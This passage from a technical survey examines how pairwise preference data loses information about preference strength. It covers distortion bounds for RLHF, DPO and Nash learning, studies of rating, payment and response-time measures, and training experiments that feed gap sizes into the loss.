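Now let x come from the Nash policy and z from the best permitted policy. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average. The right side must be too, and therefore

$$\frac{\bar u(\text{best policy})}{\bar u(\text{Nash policy})} \le \frac{1}{4\ell} = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

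Nash learning doesn't recover the lost intensities. In the 51–49 example with η at 50, it chooses the worse response, as RLHF does. Its advantage is that it guards against every permitted alternative, including the best one, without the best one having to be identified.

### How much worse RLHF and DPO can be

Gölz and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF produce the same policy in their setting, so the two methods have the same distortion. Their main results are these:

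| Method | No limit on movement from the reference policy | The same, with η at 5 | With a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About η/2 | 2.5 | About η/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about η, at most of order η² | Between 3.5 and 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with η |

The limit stands in for the usual KL penalty. The exponential result comes from populations like the one with responses a, b and c. Suppose the comparison data consist almost entirely of c, but the reference policy produces a and b equally often and c almost never. The trained policy can't move far enough to reach c, so it must choose between a and b. RLHF picks b because its reward is higher, while the best permitted policy picks a. In the general version of this example, the best permitted policy's utility is e^η/(10η) times that of RLHF, which is about 3 times when η is 5 and about 220 times when η is 10. Nash learning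 guarantees a ratio of about 5 or less when η is 10.

RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if developers choose badly which pairs to compare, even when the policy can move freely. The proof builds a chain of responses in which each one narrowly beats the one before it but has a lower average utility. With η at 5, the first response gives a utility of 0.333 to each of three equally large groups. The second gives 0 to one group and 0.488 to each of the other two. Its average is 0.325, but it wins 50.9% of comparisons against the first. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted reward rises at every step while average utility falls toward zero.

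Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that RLHF is much better than these results suggest. They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the reference policy produces. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under these two distributions. For a representative range of penalty strengths, they find a distortion of order ηB, up to logarithmic factors. When the distributions match, the distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant. Their analysis covers a version of RLHF that clips the learned rewards.

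The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues left the matched case open, and their exponential example needs an enormous mismatch. With η at 10, c must appear in the data about 3,100 times as often as a or b before RLHF prefers b to a. The reference policy must also give c almost no probability. If it gave c even a one-in-a-million chance, a policy with the same limit on movement could raise that chance to about 6%. Because c is so much better than the others, this would cut the ratio from 220 to about 1.3. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". Developers who collect comparisons between the reference model's own responses are close to the matched case, while those who run DPO on other models' responses may be further from it.

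### What the bounds assume

All these results are about a single prompt. They assume that training can produce any policy within the limit on movement, and that the developer has enough comparisons to know the win rate of every pair. In practice, people compare only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so Nash learning, like RLHF, depends on guesses about the win rates of the remaining pairs.

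The bounds also assume that everyone's utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1 and that η is the same for everyone. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a person might choose their worst response over their best one in 1% of comparisons. This implies an η of about 4.6 and a distortion of about 2.34 for Nash learning, which they consider reasonable.

But η could be far larger if the stakes vary widely within one prompt. Suppose, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example, that correcting a dangerous error in a response to a medical question is worth 100, while correcting a spelling mistake in another response is worth 0.2. On a scale where the error counts as 1, the spelling mistake counts as 0.002. If people still choose the correctly spelled response 95% of the time, η is about 1,470, and Nash learning is guaranteed to achieve only 1/740 of the best average utility. The guarantee disappears if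 there is no noise and people always pick their favourite. Gölz and colleagues report that the distortion of every method then grows with the number of responses, and that Borda's is infinite.

These bounds are worst cases, and the actual loss is small when people mostly agree. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves a bound that depends on how far the best policy falls short of giving each person their own favourite. If η is 5 and the average shortfall is 0.02, a policy that no permitted alternative beats loses at most about 0.03 in average utility. If everyone has the same favourite and the policy can choose it, the loss is zero. In the medical example, almost everyone would prefer a response without the dangerous error, so the huge worst-case ratio would probably not arise.

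Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion with people's ratings of four coffees, a mild test because little is at stake in the choice. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on those comparisons, and checked the results against ratings they had held back. In the group that did worst, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28. Their own method, which can serve different groups different responses, reduced this to 1.08.

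A policy that responds to who is asking can beat the benchmark. If half of all users value one response at 1 and the other at 0, and the rest have the opposite preferences, every policy that treats them alike averages 0.5, while a policy that gives each group its preferred response averages 1.

The same mathematics applies to leaderboards that rank models by people's votes, where each "option" is a model and each "person" is a user with a particular prompt. A model slightly better on 51% of prompts and much worse on the other 49% can therefore rank first. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, fits a Bradley–Terry model to such votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. The pairs it compares are therefore not independent draws, and without that independence distortion can be unbounded.

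### What richer comparisons would recover

The lower bound for all methods depends on each person giving only one comparison. If each person compared every pair many times, choosing afresh each time, a developer could recover that person's utilities up to a constant and find the best policy exactly.

Two comparisons per person can help. Suppose a developer asks each person to compare y with y′, and then y with a close paraphrase of y′. In an indifferent population, people who choose independently each time will favour y both times or neither time in half of cases. In a population split between strong opposed preferences, with a gap of 1 and η = 5, they will do so in about 99% of cases. The overall vote is 50–50 in both populations, but the developer can tell them apart by how often each person's two answers agree.

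Halpern and colleagues report that, if utilities are linear in known features of the responses and mild structural conditions hold, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences are distributed across the population. The developer could then maximise average utility or any other measure of welfare. They also describe a result showing that asking people to pick the best of three responses identifies almost everything in a related model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes similar work on DPO that found ordinary pairwise labels can mix the preferences of hidden groups so that no algorithm can separate them without further structure or three-way feedback.

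To use this information, a developer must record which answers came from the same person and change the training method. Gölz and colleagues proved that even with several comparisons per person, their lower bound still holds for any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other by majority vote. Both RLHF without a penalty and Nash learning have this property. A slight change to the coin-toss example makes the best response narrowly lose every vote, so a method can choose it only by going against the majority.

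### Win rate as the only grounded evaluation

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, start from a different question. They ask which measures of a model's quality the comparison data can support without further assumptions, and they set two conditions. When there is just one prompt, one response and one opponent, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the response. When there are several, it must weight each case by how often it occurs. They proved that the only measures satisfying both conditions have the form

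$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,y_0}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where y is the model's response to prompt x, y₀ is an opponent's response, and h is any increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Borda scores are win rates against the responses in the comparison data, and Nash learning maximises the win rate against the strongest permitted opponent. Average reward also has this form, up to a constant, but only if the Bradley–Terry model is true of the pooled choices. When people disagree, it usually isn't.

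The theorem leaves h open, and choosing it is partly a judgment about intensity. Under the ordinary win rate, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 89% to 99%. Under the log odds, which correspond to Bradley–Terry rewards, the second rise counts about six times as much. We can't tell from the data which is right. No choice of h helps in the 51–49 example with η at 50, because y wins most comparisons and every increasing function ranks it first.

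This is a strong argument against reading average utility into comparison data, but a weaker one for making win rate the goal, because a developer may know from another source that a wrong answer would injure someone. The condition that cases be weighted by how often they occur also means a developer can give a rare medical prompt extra weight only by adding that weight to the distribution of prompts beforehand.

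Zhang and Ranganath classify RLHF and Nash learning as methods that optimise win rate, and DPO as one that doesn't, because a lower DPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate. But in their experiments, the methods that optimise win rate performed worse than the theory suggests because their objectives were hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted a model's performance better than the choice of win-rate objective did.

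## Studies of how well people report strength of preference

Developers could fill the gaps in comparison data by asking people how much better one response is than another, or whether either response is good enough. Whitfill and Slocum write that earlier researchers avoided such questions because they expected noisy answers, inconsistent use of scales and extra work for annotators. Several studies have now measured these problems.

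### Willingness to pay for a better response

Whitfill and Slocum built CardinalPrefs, a public dataset of over 25,000 pairs of responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, picked the better response in each pair and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. For part of the dataset, they measured the strength of their preference against a reference improvement instead of in money. Giving an amount reportedly took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing.

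Asking labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another has an advantage over asking for ratings, because $5 is five times $1, whereas a response rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1. The dollar amounts therefore measure the gap between two responses in the same unit on every prompt, but they don't measure how good either response is. A labeler might pay $20 to replace an answer that recommends a lethal dose with one that recommends a merely dangerous dose, and also $20 to replace a good answer with an excellent one.

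The amounts seem to follow common sense. In one example with a high value (6.34), the worse response to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In one with a low value (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and the better one was more formal and informative.

Whitfill and Slocum also tested whether a model could predict the amounts. They trained one model on the amounts and another with ordinary DPO on the choices alone, then compared each model's gaps in implicit reward with held-out amounts. The first model's mean squared error was 55.92% lower. The amounts therefore aren't pure noise, but this measure favours a model trained to minimise the same error. It also doesn't separate errors in the size of the gaps from errors in their order. If the true gaps are 1 and 3, a model that predicts 2 for both has a mean squared error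 of 1, while a model that predicts 4 and 8 has an error of 17, even though only the second model ranks the gaps correctly.

Whitfill and Slocum also found that the distribution of the amounts has a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic curve, and they count this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This evidence is weak because the model describes how choices vary when people judge the same pair repeatedly, and it doesn't determine how the size of the gap varies from one pair to another.

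Labelers agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small separate set of pairs. In the training data, only one labeler judged each pair, so averaging can't remove an individual's errors.

### Stated and real payments

The amounts that labelers stated in CardinalPrefs were hypothetical. The labelers earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with each other, which gave them a reason to guess what others would say. Whitfill and Slocum defend stated amounts by citing a 2005 meta-analysis of 28 studies by James Murphy and others. They summarise it as finding that stated and real payments are "not majorly dissimilar", but the median ratio of stated to real amounts was 1.35, and in some studies it was far higher. A 2020 meta-analysis by Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt found that people overstated what they would pay by about 21% on average.

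If labelers overstated every amount by the same factor, it wouldn't change which model is best, but uneven exaggeration could. For example, they might overstate what they would pay for better medical advice because that seems the responsible answer, but be realistic about better formatting. We can't tell from either meta-analysis whether this happens, since neither covered payments for a chatbot's answers.

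### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Rating each response separately would give both a level and a gap. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and direct choices lead to the same preferences. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 for responses by a small language model, and separately collected choices between pairs of the same responses. This table shows the results for 500 pairs that people judged:

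| | Chose "equal" | Chose response 1 | Chose response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods agreed on only 40.6% of pairs. Most disagreements involved a tie under one method. The methods favoured opposite responses on 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs on which both favoured a response.

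Ratings may still be useful despite these mismatches. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with each other, giving half a point when only one of two judgments was a tie. One annotator's choices agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Ratings and choices agreed about 63% of the time under the same scoring, so changing the method altered the answers about as much as changing the annotator. The pairs on which ratings and choices disagreed also tended to be close in quality.

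Ratings can be noisy even with careful instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), annotators had a detailed rubric, a reference answer that deserved a 5, and half an hour of training. Two annotators gave the same score out of 5 only 52.2% of the time, and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time.

The most careful study comparing the two methods, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), used paintings rather than text. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings using both comparisons and ratings. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons still produced more agreement when both methods used the same number of judgments.

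However, experts compared only paintings in the same category, so the comparisons couldn't show how a landscape's score related to a portrait's. Zhao and colleagues therefore used comparisons to order the paintings and used ratings on which the experts largely agreed to fix the scale. Two ways of turning comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 differed by 0.28 points on average without these ratings and by 0.16 with them. Developers could combine ratings and comparisons of language-model responses in the same way, with prompts in place of categories.

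### "Slightly better" and "much better"

With graded preferences, annotators report a rough strength along with each choice. In the dataset released with *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two responses from 1 to 5 and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better. The graded preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. This is much closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, but the annotators gave both judgments in the same task and may have wanted to be consistent. The comparisons also captured differences that the helpfulness ratings missed, since annotators favoured one response overall in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

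At first, annotators agreed only moderately on which response was better and by how much. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after the developers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs with large remaining disagreements, and to 0.878 after they also excluded pairs whose average label was near zero. The higher figures cover only the remaining pairs. The filtering removed some pairs on which people really disagree, and a developer who wants to represent a whole population may need those most.

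*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people give the same preferences when asked again. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance in so small a sample.

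Even reliable labels leave the size of the steps unclear. HelpSteer's scoring assigns 1 to "slightly better" and 3 to "much better", a ratio of three to one. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and we ignore ties, the repeat rates above imply reward gaps of about 0.9 and 1.7, a ratio of roughly two to one. Both ratios are far smaller than the difference in stakes between a spelling mistake and a dangerous medical error, yet annotators could label a response "much" worse for either one.

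### Inferring strength from votes and response times

Developers can also infer strength of preference without asking extra questions, for example from how often people declare a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on Chatbot Arena are more common when two models are nearly equal, with a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and its winning margin. Many analyses discard ties, which removes some of this evidence.

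Win rates measure strength of preference less directly than the Bradley–Terry model assumes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that votes between two versions of the same model are more one-sided than the Bradley–Terry model predicts from their scores, as if the score gap were 37% larger. For example, the overall scores implied that yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. A plausible explanation is that people can more easily tell which response is better when the two are similar. A high win rate would then partly reflect how easy the difference is to see.

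Response times could supply what win rates miss. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up noisily in favour of one response until it reaches a threshold. If the evidence moves at an average speed equal to the reward gap v, and the thresholds are at ½ and −½, then

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(v),\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{\tanh(v/2)}{2v}$$

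where T is the time to decide. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with η at 1. The second follows because the average distance the evidence travels equals its average speed times the average time. Dividing the difference between the two responses' shares of the choices by twice the average time gives v exactly.

Response times add the most information when preferences are strong, because the logistic curve is flat there. When the gap grows from 5 to 10, the win rate rises only from 99.3% to 99.995%, but the average response time halves, from 0.099 to 0.050. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found the same pattern in its analyses and experiments. Recording response times costs almost nothing, according to *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025).

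People also take longer to choose when they read slowly or when a response is long. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those by the same annotator, and uses only the order of the times. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, this method matched a Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as much data. But the simulated times were generated on the assumption that stronger preferences lead to faster choices.

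The assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences could fail when the stakes are highest. An annotator can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need several minutes to check whether a dose is safe. The preference about spelling would then look stronger, even though the safety of the dose matters much more.

### Votes that both responses are bad

All these measures of strength concern gaps. Chatbot Arena also collects information about level, because voters can say that both responses are bad instead of picking one or declaring a tie. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, include these votes by imagining a "bad" model with a score of zero. If models A and B have scores s_A and s_B on a prompt, then

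$$P(\text{both bad})=\frac{1}{1+e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}$$

Two models with scores of 1 would get this vote 15.5% of the time, and two with scores of −1 would get it 58% of the time. Ordinary votes would be split evenly within both pairs, so the difference in level would show up only in votes from the extra button.

People's standards change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes comparing models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. It rose in all 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. In Frick and colleagues' formula, that average increase would lower the scores of two equal models from 1 to about 0.5, although neither model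 had changed.

Several checks suggest that the voters changed. The rise remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and it appeared among returning voters judging the same pair. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher in their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. But the data can't show how the same person would judge the same response a year later, because they identify voters only by network address and contain no prompt text. Chen and colleagues also can't tell whether voters expected more or just noticed more flaws.

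Comparisons were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen in 2023, but few people were voting then. This is good evidence for relying on comparisons when combining feedback from different years.

The drift in level can also be partly corrected. For each of 18 models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

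Some developers collect information about how good responses are in absolute terms and then discard it. Annotators for both HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 could say that neither response was valid. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed every pair that even one annotator marked this way. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs gets no information about which prompts had only bad responses.

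### When people use the same scale differently

Annotators may favour different parts of the same rating scale. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) measured this by how much their score ranges overlap. If one person's scores run from 1 to 4 and another's from 3 to 5, they share the range from 3 to 4, which is one point of the four between 1 and 5, or 25%. Using a ten-point scale made little difference to the problem, but the choice of texts had a notable effect.

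HelpSteer3 shows why differences in reported strength of preference are hard to interpret. Two companies supplied its 6,400 annotators. One company's annotators most often called a response "better", while the other's judgments clustered around no overall preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments. But the second company's annotators worked on multilingual prompts, which may have been easier, so the responses may have differed less.

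Money has a similar problem, because a dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If Ana would pay $10 for an improvement and Ben would pay $2, Ana may care more about it or just have more to spend. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, which removes any difference between labelers that scales all of one person's amounts by the same factor. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying all rewards by one constant is harmless, but the theorem doesn't cover using a different constant for each labeler.

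Suppose Ana values two medical corrections at $10 and $30, and Ben values two improvements in style at $0.10 and $0.30. Dividing Ana's values by $10 and Ben's by $0.10 gives both of them values of 1 and 3, which removes the difference in stakes. Assigning prompts at random would make such a difference between their prompts unlikely over thousands of pairs, but the division would still erase any real difference in how much the labelers care.

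Survey researchers also use anchoring vignettes as a remedy. Everyone rates the same few descriptions of imaginary people or cases, and researchers use those ratings to interpret each person's other answers. In a 2004 study, Gary King and colleagues found that people in China rated their own political influence higher than people in Mexico rated theirs. The order reversed when the researchers compared these self-ratings with each group's ratings of the same imaginary citizens.

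Annotators could do the same with a few fixed responses. Suppose Ana rates a barely acceptable response 3 and an excellent one 7, while Ben rates them 5 and 9. Ana's 4 then corresponds to Ben's 6. If each person's scale has even steps, two shared responses are enough to work out how the scales differ in level and step size. Rating the same responses again later could also show whether a person's standards had risen.

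The method assumes that each person judges the anchors by the same standard as everything else, and that different people see the same quality in them. A doctor might rate a medical anchor very low because of an error that other annotators miss. The correction would treat this as harsh scoring and raise all the doctor's other ratings. Anchors that everyone understands avoid this problem, but they may not show how people use the scale on specialised prompts.

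The reference improvement in CardinalPrefs sets the unit in a similar way and avoids the problem of unequal incomes. But if Ana values that improvement twice as much as Ben does, setting its value to 1 for both of them hides the difference.

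## Training experiments on the size of preferences

People's ratings of how much better one response is than another are noisy, but they could still improve training if the errors mostly average out over thousands of pairs. Researchers have tested this by including the size of the gap between each pair of responses in the loss, and by changing how GRPO scales its rewards.

### How the size of a gap enters the loss

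Let d be the gap in DPO's implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected response, and let g be a measured gap, such as a payment or a difference in ratings. DPO's loss, −log σ(d), doesn't contain g. Three other losses do:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Regression:}&\quad (d-g)^2\\
\text{Margin:}&\quad -\log\sigma(d-\lambda g)\\
\text{Soft label:}&\quad -\sigma(\eta g)\log\sigma(d)-\big(1-\sigma(\eta g)\big)\log\sigma(-d)
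\end{aligned}$$

Whitfill and Slocum's method, cardinal DPO, uses regression to train the implicit gap d to equal the measured gap g. Viano and colleagues' margin loss keeps DPO's form but subtracts λg from d, where λ reflects how much the developer trusts the ratings. The soft-label loss converts g into the share of votes that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and trains the policy to match that share. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, show that DPO is the special case of this loss in which every measured gap is infinite.

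The losses differ in how much extra weight they give to large gaps. The table compares how strongly each loss widens d for the two example pairs from CardinalPrefs, worth 6.34 and 0.13, at the start of training, when d is zero. Both λ and η are set to 1.

| Loss | Push on the 6.34 pair relative to the 0.13 pair | Where the push ends |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | Never |
| Margin | 1.9 | Never |
| Soft label | 15 | d = g |
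| Regression | 49 | d = g |

The margin has more effect later in training. When d has reached 3 for both pairs, the margin loss pushes about 18 times harder on the pair with the larger gap, while DPO barely pushes on either.

The losses also treat near-ties differently. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rated the two responses about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback's pairs. DPO counts such a pair as a full win for one response, whereas regression aims for a gap of about zero between them. None of these losses uses the absolute level of the ratings.

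### Three tests of cardinal DPO

Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment considered every mixture of two models that differed on three prompts, so the mixing weight was the only adjustable number. The reference policy was an even mixture. Labelers chose the better response to each prompt, stated what they would pay for it, and said which model they preferred overall. A method succeeded if it put more weight on a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other. Cardinal DPO succeeded in 90.27% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.29%.

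If each model always gives the same response to a prompt, DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, and cardinal DPO favours the one with the larger total payment. The experiment therefore tests whether adding up payments predicts a labeler's overall preference better than counting wins does. The two methods favoured different models in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that labelers preferred cardinal DPO's choice in 32 of these, DPO's in 4 and neither in 12.

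This is good evidence that payments contain information that choices lack, but counting wins was enough in five cases out of six. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the design and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the difference may be somewhat inflated.

The second experiment used a reward model instead of people to score pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. Cardinal DPO learned from the difference between the two scores, while DPO learned only from which score was higher. Both methods fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the same reward model then scored the results on 1,000 held-out prompts. Cardinal DPO raised the average score about 50% more than DPO did, and it had raised the score more after 2,000 steps than DPO had after 14,000. Because the same reward model supplied the labels and the final scores, the measured gaps contained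 no error, whereas gaps measured from human labels would.

The third experiment repeated this training with the human payments:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
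| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, Cardinal DPO did better on pairs where labelers would pay more and worse on style. But neither method learned to rank the pairs well, since guessing would rank 50% of them correctly. The style figures match 6/9 and 5/9, which suggests that group had very few pairs. On knowledge tests such as MMLU, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

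The choice of β mattered more than the method. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, cardinal DPO ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%. With β at 0.25, both ranked only 34.0% correctly, worse than guessing. But cardinal DPO had higher payment-weighted accuracy than DPO at all three settings.

Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult prompts on which a judge model compares responses with GPT-4's. Cardinal DPO won about 55% more often than DPO, which is only two extra wins per hundred comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error, but *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports confidence intervals of about one point either way for other models that scored around 5%. The difference is therefore probably more than noise in the benchmark, although a second training run might give a different one. In that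 paper's own runs with a Mistral model of the same size, DPO scored above 12.7% after careful tuning on UltraFeedback, so better tuning and different data can apparently add several times as much as the payments did.

### Ratings as a margin

Viano and colleagues tested the margin loss on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured win rates against GPT-4 on two benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. The margin loss ranked first in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the others. Methods that used only the choices did worse, and so did regression on the ratings alone, which uses the same loss as cardinal DPO.

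Some of this gain may come from the policy moving further from the reference policy rather than from the ratings. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the ratings are accurate, the margin loss is lowest when d equals (1 + λ)g. With λ at 1, as in the main experiments, the policy moves as far from the reference policy as it would under DPO with half the β. Viano and colleagues kept β at 0.1 for DPO but tried five settings of λ on one of the models. Running DPO with β at 0.05 would help separate the two explanations.

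They also corrupted the ratings by swapping the two scores in some pairs. With λ at 4, performance fell quickly as the share of swapped pairs rose to 30%. With λ at 1, the swaps had almost no effect. A developer with unreliable ratings can therefore use the method safely with λ at 1. But if swapping the scores in 30% of pairs hardly matters, the exact sizes of the score gaps probably contributed little to the gain.

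### Comparisons after tuning

Sun and colleagues, at NVIDIA, ran a larger test that resembles Whitfill and Slocum's second experiment. A reward model scored several responses to each of 120,000 prompts, and each training pair consisted of the best response and a random one. The same reward model then judged the trained models. The researchers tuned each method separately on validation prompts. This table shows how often the trained model beat the model it started from:

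| Loss | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Soft label | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Regression | 63.3% | 72.1% |

Regression did worst, even though the gaps again contained no error. On the smaller model, it raised the average reward about three-quarters as much as DPO did, whereas Whitfill and Slocum found a 50% advantage for regression. The soft-label loss used the same gaps as regression and roughly matched DPO on the smaller model, so the form of the loss explains part of regression's poor result. The pairs may also matter, because a large gap in Sun and colleagues' data may mean only that the random response was unusually poor, not that the prompt was important.

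Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses that use only choices. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each, and many of the advantages claimed for newer methods disappeared. Tuning β alone raised one method's win rate on a summarisation task by 43.4 points.

Two of their losses, IPO and SimPO, are useful controls for experiments on the size of preferences because neither uses information about how much better one response is than the other. IPO regresses the implicit reward gap toward the same constant for every pair, and SimPO subtracts a constant margin. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 19.1% on Arena-Hard when trained with IPO, 21.5% with SimPO and 19.0% with DPO. The confidence intervals overlap, but a new loss could produce gains of this size without using the size of preferences.

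Gorbatovski and colleagues found a clearer difference between pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between two responses, and pointwise losses, which also push each response's implicit reward up or down separately. The four pairwise losses scored 19.0–21.5% on that test and the four pointwise losses scored 13.5–17.3%, but results on a 3-billion-parameter model were mixed. The researchers suspect that pointwise losses waste a network's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt together. This supports relative training when the data contain only choices. It doesn't show whether a measured reward level would help, because "chosen" and "rejected" labels don't indicate whether a response is good.

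### Group rewards without the standard deviation

Developers who want GRPO to preserve the size of the gaps can leave out the division, as in Dr. GRPO, or divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which gives every prompt in the batch the same unit:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{group}}}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}}$$

For right-or-wrong rewards, either change makes only a modest difference within a single step. In a group of eight answers, some right and some wrong, the standard deviation of the rewards is between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that dividing by it therefore changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51.

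Results on maths problems fit this. In experiments by Niu and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4% with GRPO and 53.7% with Dr. GRPO, while an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9% with GRPO and 63.0% with Dr. GRPO. On logic puzzles, the larger model scored 54.3% with GRPO and 49.0% with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also handles response length differently, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* isolates it in a simulation with 6,000 prompts and no language model. The division raised success on the hardest prompts, where training without it stalled.

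The division matters much more when rewards are fractions. *Many Right Answers* studies models that recommend lists of items, with a reward based on the share of people who named an item. If 40 people responded and only one named an item in any of the group's lists, the rewards hardly differ. After the division, an item with that single vote gets the same advantage as one that all 40 people named. In one run on a 3-billion-parameter model, training became unstable after about 850 steps, and the KL divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.6 to 47. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation avoided this. But dividing within each group helped a 2-billion-parameter model trained with a control on length, so the instability isn't inevitable.

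*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) calculates the same effect for models that may attempt a question or abstain. If a valid attempt earns only slightly more than abstaining, the rewards in a group can be nearly equal, and dividing by their tiny spread strongly pushes the model to attempt the question.

When a gap is tiny, even its sign may be wrong. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge that adds random error to each score. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation s, then the chance that a response's advantage has the correct sign is

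$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\Delta|}{s\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where Δ is the response's true distance from the group mean, G is the group size and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a group of eight, the sign is wrong about 14% of the time if Δ equals s, and about 46% of the time if Δ is a tenth of s. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then enlarges these unreliable advantages.

### The case for ranks

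Another way to handle unreliable scores is to discard them and keep only the ranking. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), on image generation, uses the term "illusory advantage" for a large advantage that comes from a tiny difference in scores. It replaces each image's score with the share of other images in its group that it beats in direct comparisons. This should help if a judge compares images more reliably than it scores them. But small differences can still count as large ones, because a judge that consistently detects a trivial flaw will produce win rates from 0 to 1.

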